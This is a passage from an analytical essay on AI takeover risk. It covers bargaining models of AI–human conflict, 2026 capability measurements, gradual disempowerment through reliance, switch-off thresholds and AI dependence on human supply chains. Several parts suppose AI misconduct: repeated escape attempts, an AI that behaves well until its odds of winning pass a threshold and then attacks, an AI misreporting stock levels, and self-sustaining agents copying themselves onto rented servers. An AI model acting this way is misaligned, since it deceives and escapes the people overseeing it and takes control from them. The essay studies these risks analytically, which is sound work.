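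A far weaker AI could also become dangerous by making many escape attempts. An attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since people would presumably fix the weakness that the first few exposed, provided they noticed the failures.

An AI comparable in strength to humans has reasons both to fight and to make a deal. Each side could badly hurt the other, so a deal would prevent a lot of harm, but each also has a fair chance of winning. As the AI's chance of winning rises, its behaviour may change suddenly. For example, one AI in Saklakov's model needs about a 51 per cent chance of success for confronting people to be worthwhile. A rise from 30 to 50 per cent gives it no reason to act differently, but a further rise to 52 per cent gives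 it a reason to attack. An AI that calculates in this way could therefore behave well until shortly before it attacks, even if it had not been waiting for an opportunity.

If an AI is far stronger than people and fighting would destroy little, a peace deal could leave people with only 1 or 2 per cent of what is at stake. A deal is still possible because both sides would do slightly better than by fighting. But it would save only 1 per cent of the total, and even a small obstacle, such as the time it takes to negotiate or doubt about whether people would keep their word, could outweigh that benefit for the AI. The AI could then reasonably decide not to seek a deal.

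How bad a 1 per cent share would be for people depends on the total. If advanced AI made the world a hundred times richer, people with 1 per cent of the wealth might be no poorer than before. They would still have lost nearly all say over what happens to the rest.

The last two rows of the table have the same chance of winning and very different results. The most that people can keep in any deal that the AI prefers to fighting is

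1 − w(1 − d).

If the AI is certain to win (w = 1), the best deal people can get is worth d, the amount the fight would destroy. A capability gap therefore leaves people with almost nothing only if it also means that the AI would lose little by fighting. Goldstein's comparison with people and ants assumes this, but it is less clear for an AI that runs on chips and power stations, which a war might wreck.

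A high d also doesn't guarantee people a good deal, because the formula gives the top of the range. If the AI could make a single offer and refuse to negotiate, it would offer people barely more than fighting is worth to them. In the last row, that value is less than 1 per cent.

To place an actual AI in the table, we would need to know how differences in ability affect the chance of winning. Economists who model contests often assume that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths raised to some exponent. If the exponent is 1, an AI twice as strong as its opponents has odds of 2 to 1, so w is 67 per cent. If the exponent is 5, the same AI has odds of 32 to 1, so w is 97 per cent. The exponent differs between kinds of contest, and no one has observed a contest between people and a capable AI that could be used to estimate it. So even if we measured the gap precisely,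 w would remain very uncertain.

### Where AI abilities stood in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. METR usually reports the time horizon for a 50 per cent success rate, and most of its tasks involve software.

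In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the exact figures. A pseudonymous blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), redid METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

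Multiplying the horizon by the same factor is also not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizons of today's best models are well past 30 minutes, so this finding doesn't suggest that their recent progress was easy.

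The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point jump equals roughly four months of progress at that pace.

Progress may be less general than an index of this kind suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it easy to train AI by rewarding correct results. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

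Research judgement is harder to check, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) was designed to isolate part of it. It gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight open-ended AI research problems. Participants chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI coder wrote and ran the programs for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The standard for each problem was the best attempt by any expert who tried it.

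Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. On average it was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The models are pulling ahead faster in efficiency than in the quality of their final results. Their efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results had doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The efficiency results also make Epoch's index more concrete, because an increase of about 4.6 points on the index had gone with a doubling of efficiency on these problems since December 2025.

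TasteVal has important limits, most of which Jaffe and Sherburn point out. They chose problems that were quick to score. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn had 540 AI submissions classified, and neither these nor the experts' submissions contained a component new to the literature.

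AI does worse when a task requires more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two such tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) separately evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

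Some critics think even the results on software are misleading. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons implied by benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For the same models at an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that real work is much messier than the tests.

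A difference that large is hard to dismiss, but some of it may come from how the comparison was made. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons by converting scores on Epoch's index into METR's units. Anthropic has also published little comparable data, and Naam criticises it for disclosing too little.

Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders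 therefore have to take much of any estimate of the capability gap on trust.

These figures don't measure an AI's chance of winning a conflict. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to convert a percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test into a probability of victory. The newer measures have a similar limit, because they test how well an AI does when nobody is trying to stop it. An AI that can finish a 27-hour software task half the time might do much worse at an equally long break-in while a security team was changing the passwords. If a plan has three stages and the AI has an even chance at each, the plan succeeds one time in eight.

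The figures could also understate the danger. They mostly describe a single attempt by a single system, while a real attempt might involve thousands of copies. They also measure only the AI's side of the gap, and there is no comparable index of how quickly developers and governments could detect a rogue AI and shut it down.

### Ability is not power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who fear highly capable AI overlook the difference between its capability and its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. An AI becomes powerful only if people connect it to important systems or fail to stop it from connecting itself. Companies can limit its permissions, monitor it and require it to perform well in minor roles first. On this view, AI could become much more capable without people losing control of it.

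Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with unaided people. People have always owed their power more to their tools than to their brains, and AI is another tool, so the right comparison is between an AI acting alone and people using AI. They doubt that the AI would have an overwhelming advantage even in some of the skills that matter most in a conflict. For example, they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. Chess is a poor guide to such tasks because much of their difficulty comes from chance, which intelligence cannot remove.

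The distinction between ability and power is sound, and it fits the other accounts. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that the severity of the risk depends on an AI's autonomy, its access to outside systems and the safeguards around it, as well as its capability. An AI with the skill to break into any bank still cannot do so without a network connection. The weak results on judgement tasks and Naam's workplace figures also support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that success on tests will turn into real-world influence more slowly than the tests suggest. The figures from 2026 do not test their predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

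It is less clear whether people with AI tools can keep pace. The most direct evidence comes from a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models to help. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. So better AI makes people better at this kind of work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

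But the same result implies that a company's defenders using Opus 4.6 would have taken nearly twice as long as attackers using Fable 5 to do the same work, at least on this task. A developer could easily be in the defenders' position with a new model that it does not yet trust, because that model may be its most capable system and the only AI it can safely use to watch it may be an older one.

TasteVal presents a harder problem for the idea that people can keep pace with AI. An AI coder carried out all of its experts' experiments, and the rules barred the experts only from taking AI advice on which experiments to run and what the results meant. Opus 5.5 still beat them on efficiency. The experts could probably have caught up by taking its advice, but in a contest with an AI, advice helps only if the adviser is on their side. Even if people are formally in charge of the adviser, when they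 cannot judge its advice for themselves, most of the ability on their side belongs to another AI that they are trusting.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest where people limit what an AI can reach, because such limits don't require anyone to match its abilities. A developer doesn't have to be better than a model at fraud if the model has no access to the payment system. But such limits also keep the model from doing useful work, such as paying bills, and that loss grows as AI gets better at the work.

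## How human reliance on AI weakens control

Limits on what an AI can access protect people only as long as people are willing to keep them. The more people rely on AI, the more they lose by restricting a system or switching it off. They can lose control this way even if no AI ever works against them.

### How reliance builds up

If a supermarket chain hands its food orders and delivery plans to an AI that wastes less and costs less than its human planners, rival chains that keep their planners have to charge more and lose customers, because profit margins in groceries are thin. Most of them switch to AI too. The planners find other jobs, and nobody trains new ones. Within a few years the chains have rebuilt their warehouses around the AI's hourly plans and hold two days of stock instead of ten. Going back would then mean finding people who know the work, rebuilding the warehouses and putting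 up with empty shelves in the meantime.

Each step made business sense, and no chain ever decided to give up control. Competition makes the process hard to stop, because a chain that foresees losing control still loses customers if it doesn't adopt AI.

As long as the managers can check the AI's plans and change its priorities, relying on it is not yet passive loss of control. But the planners were the people who knew how to check those plans.

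Reliance on AI can also lead to more reliance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle AI far more capable than people, argues that once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more of it to keep up. If a supermarket's suppliers use AI to change their prices every minute, for instance, no human buyer can respond in time. AI that began by writing emails ends up running departments and supply chains too complex for people to manage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose the skills they would need to take over again, while shutting the AI off becomes increasingly disruptive. They don't measure how fast this happens, and it would happen slowly wherever AI turned out to be unreliable or expensive.

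### When institutions no longer need people

The best-known account of where such changes could lead is the theory of gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out in the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Its central premise is that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. People steer institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions can't function without them. An employer must offer wages that people will accept, and a government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If AI can do the work, that reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions broadly produce what people want, not that they are just.

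People would lose their wages and their part in business decisions. Firms would have less reason to make what people want if most of their customers were other automated firms.

A state that used AI to raise revenue, run its offices and police its streets would depend less on its citizens' taxes and cooperation, so protests and strikes would put less pressure on it. Several governments that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, since they collect little tax and allow few political rights. But Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive the change.

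Reliance on AI could weaken people's control over culture even if they still choose what to read and watch. AI could come to produce most of the news, entertainment and arguments they choose from, and even much of their companionship. Harmful ideas could then spread because they hold attention, including the idea that handing more decisions to AI is always sensible.

The three changes could reinforce one another. People with less income have less political influence to defend it, and a culture that favours handing over decisions weakens resistance in both areas. None of this requires AI systems to seek power or conspire.

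Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority, but have no real influence on where civilisation is going. The British King has a similar kind of formal authority over taxes. The tax office collects money in his name, but he has no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it.

### The switch-off threshold

Simple arithmetic shows how reliance blunts the off switch. Suppose people switch an AI off when

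chance of disaster × loss from disaster > cost of doing without the AI.

People should switch off an AI once the chance of disaster is higher than the cost of doing without the AI divided by the loss the disaster would cause. Suppose a failure of the supermarkets' AI could cause a food shortage with a loss of 1,000. In the first year the supermarkets still have human planners and doing without the AI would cost 10, so people should switch it off if the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. Five years later the planners have gone, the cost has risen to 200 and the threshold has risen to 20 per cent.

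Now suppose engineers discover that the AI has been misreporting stock levels, and they put the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent, which makes the expected loss 50. In the first year, that is more than switching the AI off would cost. Five years later, switching it off would cost four times the expected loss, even though nobody has become more careless and the AI has done nothing to protect itself.

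| Situation | Cost of doing without AI | Loss from disaster | Switch off above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planners still in their jobs | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Planners gone | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Planners gone, but a trained reserve exists | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Planners gone, and the AI could cause a worse disaster | 200 | 4,000 | 5% |

The bottom row shows that more reliance doesn't always raise the threshold, because an AI that runs more of the food supply can also do more damage when it fails. Reliance makes people less willing to shut an AI off only if the harm from doing without it grows faster than the harm they fear from leaving it on.

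The calculation also changes if the danger persists. An annual risk of 5 per cent adds up to about 23 per cent over five years, which would justify a one-off cost of 200. But a manager who expects to move on after two years may see no reason to pay it.

A single firm may also wait too long to stop using an AI. Suppose one chain's AI could cause the whole shortage, at a loss of 1,000, of which the chain would bear only 100. If doing without the AI costs the chain 20, it will stop using the AI only when the chance of disaster passes 20 per cent. For the country as a whole, the right threshold is 2 per cent.

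In Saklakov's model, an AI that faces less risk of shutdown has less to gain from confronting people. Reliance on an AI could therefore make open conflict less likely, but the reason is that people would put up with more misbehaviour before shutting it down.

### Rivals who won't wait

Much of the cost of doing without AI can come from competitors who keep using it. Suppose 150 of the 200 in the example is business that would go to rival chains. If every chain switched off its AI at once, the cost would be 50 and the threshold would fall from 20 to 5 per cent. A national regulator could order the chains to do this, but no regulator has such authority over rival states.

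Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a modern army without AI would be outmatched, so a government couldn't remove AI from its defences without endangering the country. They also fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed a similar preference. By contrast, when scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. The switch-off formula shows why the two attitudes can differ so much. If leaders rate the harm of defeat at 900 and the harm of a disaster at 1,000, they will keep the AI running until the chance of disaster reaches 90 per cent.

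In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that a race to build superintelligence would push states to finish before they had adequate means of control. But they think states could avoid the race. They see it as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back and race only if they expect the other to, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Inspections could then be enough to prevent a race, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and the economy would not depend on it. Neither condition holds for the AI that people rely on every day. An AI that plans food deliveries can also plan ammunition deliveries, and removing it would disrupt the shops it supplies.

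Most work on rivalry concerns the United States and China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) looks at civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers don't fight each other directly. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in a dataset that goes back to 1946. The paper suggests that a side losing such a war could start using risky AI because it can't wait for safety tests. A government that has lost many of its officials might also let AI take over intelligence work and military decisions, with access to secret data and permission to act without approval. If the AI then went wrong, outsiders might be unable to tell its actions from the enemy's, and there might be no one with both the legal authority and the physical access to shut it down.

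Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and give good reasons to doubt it. Commanders may prefer weapons that behave predictably, since a failure in battle can be disastrous. AI might also strengthen a weak government by keeping better records and reducing corruption. The argument applies only if smaller powers obtain AI capable enough to be dangerous. Ordinary commercial competition might also drive AI adoption just as quickly without a war.

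### Evidence that people lose skills

The supermarket example assumes that people lose skills they stop using. Experiments have found losses after only 10 to 15 minutes with an AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked on problems with fractions, and about half of them had an AI assistant that already had the answers. After 12 problems the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Those who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these problems and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had not solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

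Some of that gap may be an artefact of how Liu and colleagues screened participants. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. In a second trial, with 667 people, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71 against 77 per cent), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. However, people chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

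Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. They varied what it cost participants to ask an AI for help, and people asked more often when help cost less. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and worse than their assisted results would have predicted. An organisation that judges its readiness by how well its staff perform with AI would therefore overestimate how well they could cope without it.

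Results from a few minutes of work on fractions may not apply to a whole career. The closest evidence on professionals comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In its review of earlier studies, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of doctors working without AI. Their detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 per cent before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards. Because the study was observational, changes in patients or workload may account for some of the fall.

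The same review includes evidence that better-designed AI help can prevent skill loss. In a trial with high-school mathematics students, unrestricted AI help lowered their later unaided results, but an AI tutor designed to guide their learning largely prevented this. Another study found no loss of skill after AI help. However, a company that buys AI to spend less on planners has little reason to pay for a slower version that keeps planners in practice.

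### Evidence that people trust AI too much

Keeping skilled people helps only if they are willing to overrule the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's bad advice or to miss a problem because the system hasn't flagged it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. The report adds that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

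But people can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

This is evidence against the idea that people simply do what a machine tells them. It is less relevant to passive loss of control, because the experiment measured only one form of automation bias, following wrong advice. It did not test whether people notice a danger that the AI never mentions, as a supervisor of the food supply would have to. A supervisor who has seen the AI perform well for five years may also trust it more than someone who has just met it in an experiment.

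### From individuals to societies

A society can keep a skill that most of its members have lost. Few people can fly an airliner, but that is enough. So even if the results on fractions and colonoscopies hold up generally, they don't prove that a country would be unable to run its food supply. That would depend on whether anyone trains a reserve of planners, and whether those planners can manage the food supply at its present size and speed. A country could also lose the skill because its planners retire and nobody replaces them, even if none of them got worse at it.

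*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests a more direct link between individuals and institutions. Before people compete with AI systems that work alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If members of those teams let the AI shape their work in ways that don't reflect human values, and the teams still outperform people working alone, more and more important work will reflect those distorted values, even though people would formally be in charge of every team. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it across an economy.

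### Why reliance might not cost people control

Societies have relied heavily on other technologies without losing control of them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense cost, but few people would say that the grid is out of control. Engineers understand it and can repair it, and it doesn't decide who should get electricity. Reliance on AI is more worrying because AI can take over the work of supervising as well as the work itself.

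*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that theories of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who would notice and organise against it. AI could provoke strikes, political movements and serious social conflict well before it ran the economy, and different countries could take very different paths. Even the decline of the British monarchy partly supports this point, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed in open struggles over who would rule.

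Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete, but opposition needs some kind of power behind it. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop being needed in this way. Resistance could therefore be very effective while people still do most of the work, and much less so afterwards.

Others think that AI loyal to people would give them more control. It could explain a 900-page bill to a voter or warn a minister that a department was drifting from its purpose. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that refusing to hand decisions to such AI could be a grave mistake. It also argues that gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a sudden takeover, because people will understand a gradual problem better as it unfolds and can use AI to help solve it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that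 people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

If AI advisers are honest and widely available, this is a strong objection. But waiting can make switching off harder to justify. In the supermarket example, a 1 per cent chance of disaster is enough to justify switching off now, but people who wait five years for better evidence need a 20 per cent chance. Waiting makes sense only if their understanding improves faster than the harm from switching off grows.

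Loyal AI also doesn't remove competition. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that even if your AI wants exactly what you want, you may have to let it do things you dislike to keep up with everyone else. A loyal AI can tell a supermarket manager that the whole industry is becoming fragile, but the manager will still lose customers if they go back to human planners while competitors keep using AI. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes eight ways people could permanently lose their influence even if they knew how to build AI that accepts shutdown and had advisers that weren't plotting against them.

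An AI loyal to a ministry might protect the ministry's budget at the public's expense. Sceptics reply that the people in charge would notice and change its instructions, which seems likely when the conflict is obvious. They also argue that people who own the AI would receive its profits, so they needn't become poor if they lose their jobs. That is true of people with large investments, but anyone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments depends on the government to keep protecting them, whereas someone with a job can recover from losing their savings.

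Finally, AI can gain power without people losing any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes the power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer gains the first kind, and so do the patients. An AI that runs the food supply well could likewise leave people with more money and time. Bales separates three things that people might lose:

- freedom from illegitimate control by AI, whose loss Bales calls domination;
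- the ability to build a good life, whose loss is incapacitation;
- influence over the direction of civilisation, whose loss is disenfranchisement.

Reliance mainly threatens the last of these. The supermarkets' customers might eat better than ever and still have no say in how the system treats them. Bales notes that people could even keep running a flourishing Earth while AI shaped the rest of the galaxy, leaving them well off but with almost no influence on the larger civilisation.

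Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require strong assumptions, especially that some AI systems have goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. This is a good reason to doubt an AI takeover, but it matters less for passive loss of control. Bales sets aside the possibility that widespread AI will make the world too complex for people to understand and shape. Bales also allows that many systems with modest goals could together produce an outcome none of them aims for, as locusts can strip a field.

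Given this distinction, anyone who fears reliance still has to say what people can no longer do or change, beyond showing that AI does more of the work. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. A reserve of trained planners would give the supermarkets' customers a way to do so, but somebody would have to pay for it through all the years when the AI was working well.

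## What happens when AI no longer needs people

As people come to rely on AI, AI systems also rely on people for chips, electricity and repairs, which people could withhold. In 1863, Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026) conclude in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that Butler could be right, but only under certain conditions and perhaps only for a time.

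An AI that needs people has less to gain by resisting their control. In Saklakov's model, an AI that defeats people goes on earning its full reward, but it would earn less if it needed people to run its power stations. Let θ (theta) be the AI's independence, the fraction of its output it could keep up without people. With β = 0.99 and h = 0.01 as before, victory is worth 99θ instead of 99, while staying under control is still worth 50.25. The chance of success that would make resisting worthwhile rises from 51 per cent at θ = 1 to 63 per cent at θ = 0.8, and at θ = 0.5 even certain victory is worth less than staying under control.

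This protection is incomplete, because an AI could defeat people and then force some of them to keep working for it.

### What AI systems still need

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that such a population would have to maintain power stations and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and operate the robots that did this work. No AI system is close to doing all of this today.

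Chips may be the hardest item to replace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a chip factory takes three to five years. The people who run one also know a great deal that nobody has written down. In Cotra and Lee's 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a very capable AI could relearn it by trial and error.

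A large data centre also draws tens to hundreds of megawatts of power. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that electricity, cooling and grid connections now limit AI more than computing does. The safety report projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

People still have to build AI data centres. In *Google data center lead says 'hundreds of thousands' of skilled trade jobs*, Fore (2026) quotes a Google manager as saying that hundreds of thousands of jobs for electricians, pipefitters and other skilled workers were open across the United States in September 2026. Killian (2026) warns in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* that the shortage could slow new data centres despite billions in funding. For now, then, the AI industry needs more human workers each year, even if each unit of computing needs fewer.

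Finally, an AI needs a person or company to own property and sign contracts for it, because it generally lacks the legal standing to do so in its own name. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an AI agent might manage without a fixed human sponsor. It would earn enough to pay for its own computing and storage, copy itself onto rented servers and rewrite its own tools as conditions changed. Such an agent would no longer depend on any particular person, but it would still need people to build and run the servers.

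### How fast the need is shrinking

*Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Meta is trying out robots that swap cables and restart servers in data centres. One worker fears that robots could take over as much as 80 per cent of the work, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. But Techstrong IT notes that the robots still need human supervision and can be slower than technicians.

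Humanoid robots could in principle do any physical job, and factories are making many more of them. The research firm Counterpoint counted over 38,000 shipped so far in 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). That is consistent with the 22,000 that Yu (2026) reported for the first half of the year in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*. But the head of a Chinese industry body claimed over 40,000 from China alone in the same six months, as Liao (2026) reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. These first-half figures differ by a factor of nearly two, so they are a poor basis for estimating growth.

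Many of these robots also do no useful work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) repeats an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were in place worldwide last year but only a few thousand were working. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records in the field, took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026.

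Simpler machines are far more common, with five million robots now working in factories (Euronews, *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested*, 2026). Lee expects specialised robots to take over 95 to 99 per cent of the work in many jobs, with a person doing the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor. AI could then still depend on people long after machines had taken over most physical work.

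Cotra and Lee disagree sharply about how long AI will need people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance in the next 20 and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Lee points to how slowly working robots spread. Delivery robots were bringing lunch to students at a university in Virginia six years ago, and they still aren't everywhere. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, so better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

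The evidence from 2026 supports Lee's view of today's robots, but it doesn't settle the forecast, because Cotra's argument is about what happens when their AI improves. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track that number over time. Nobody has done this, and θ remains unmeasured.

### A model of people and AI sharing resources

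In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks what happens to people as θ rises. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both partners better off than without each other. Mohseni compares peace with the world before AI, whereas Goldstein compares it with war.

The model divides one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest, 1 − x. How well off people are depends on their share and on how productive resources are in their hands, written s:

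people's payoff = 1 − e^(−sx)

Under the formula, each extra unit of resources is worth a little less to people than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their baseline payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI makes resources more productive, raising s to 3 in Mohseni's main example. People can then match the baseline with a third of the resources, because 3 × 1/3 = 1.

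The AI has its own goal, and its capability, κ (kappa), is how much it achieves per unit of resources. With people's help, it produces κ(1 − x), where x is the share of resources people receive. It gets that help only if x is large enough to keep people's labour and institutions going, which takes at least 5 per cent in the example. Otherwise its output falls to θκ(1 − x).

Finally, α (alpha) measures how much the AI cares about people:

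AI's payoff = (1 − α) × its output + α × people's payoff

An AI with α = 0 cares only about its own goal, and one with α = 1 cares only about people. Mohseni infers care from behaviour alone.

The pre-AI baseline is easy to confuse with the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Suppose a shopkeeper earns $100 a day until a gang arrives that could do $50 of damage a day. If the shopkeeper pays the gang $40 a day, both sides do better than at the disagreement point, where the shopkeeper would keep only $50. But the shopkeeper still does worse than at the baseline of $100.

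Mohseni writes the human disagreement point as (1 − δ) times the baseline, where δ is the fraction people would lose if bargaining failed, for example in a war or because the AI outbid them for land and energy. If δ = 0.5, they would be left with about 0.32. Any deal worth more than that is better for them than no deal, even if it leaves them far below the baseline of 0.63.

### What an uncaring AI would give

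An AI with α = 0 shares resources only to buy people's help. If it had all the resources and no help, it would produce κθ. If it gave people a share x and got their help, it would produce κ(1 − x). The deal is worth it when

κ(1 − x) > κθ, so x < 1 − θ.

The most it would give is therefore 1 − θ, the fraction of its output that it would lose without people. With s = 3, the possible results are:

| AI's independence (θ) | Most it would give | People's payoff at that share | At least 0.63? |
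| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.45 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

Exchange can keep people above the baseline only when θ is below 2/3, because they need a third of the resources and the AI would give them at most 1 − θ. That is at most half when θ = 0.5, which is enough, but at most a fifth when θ = 0.8.

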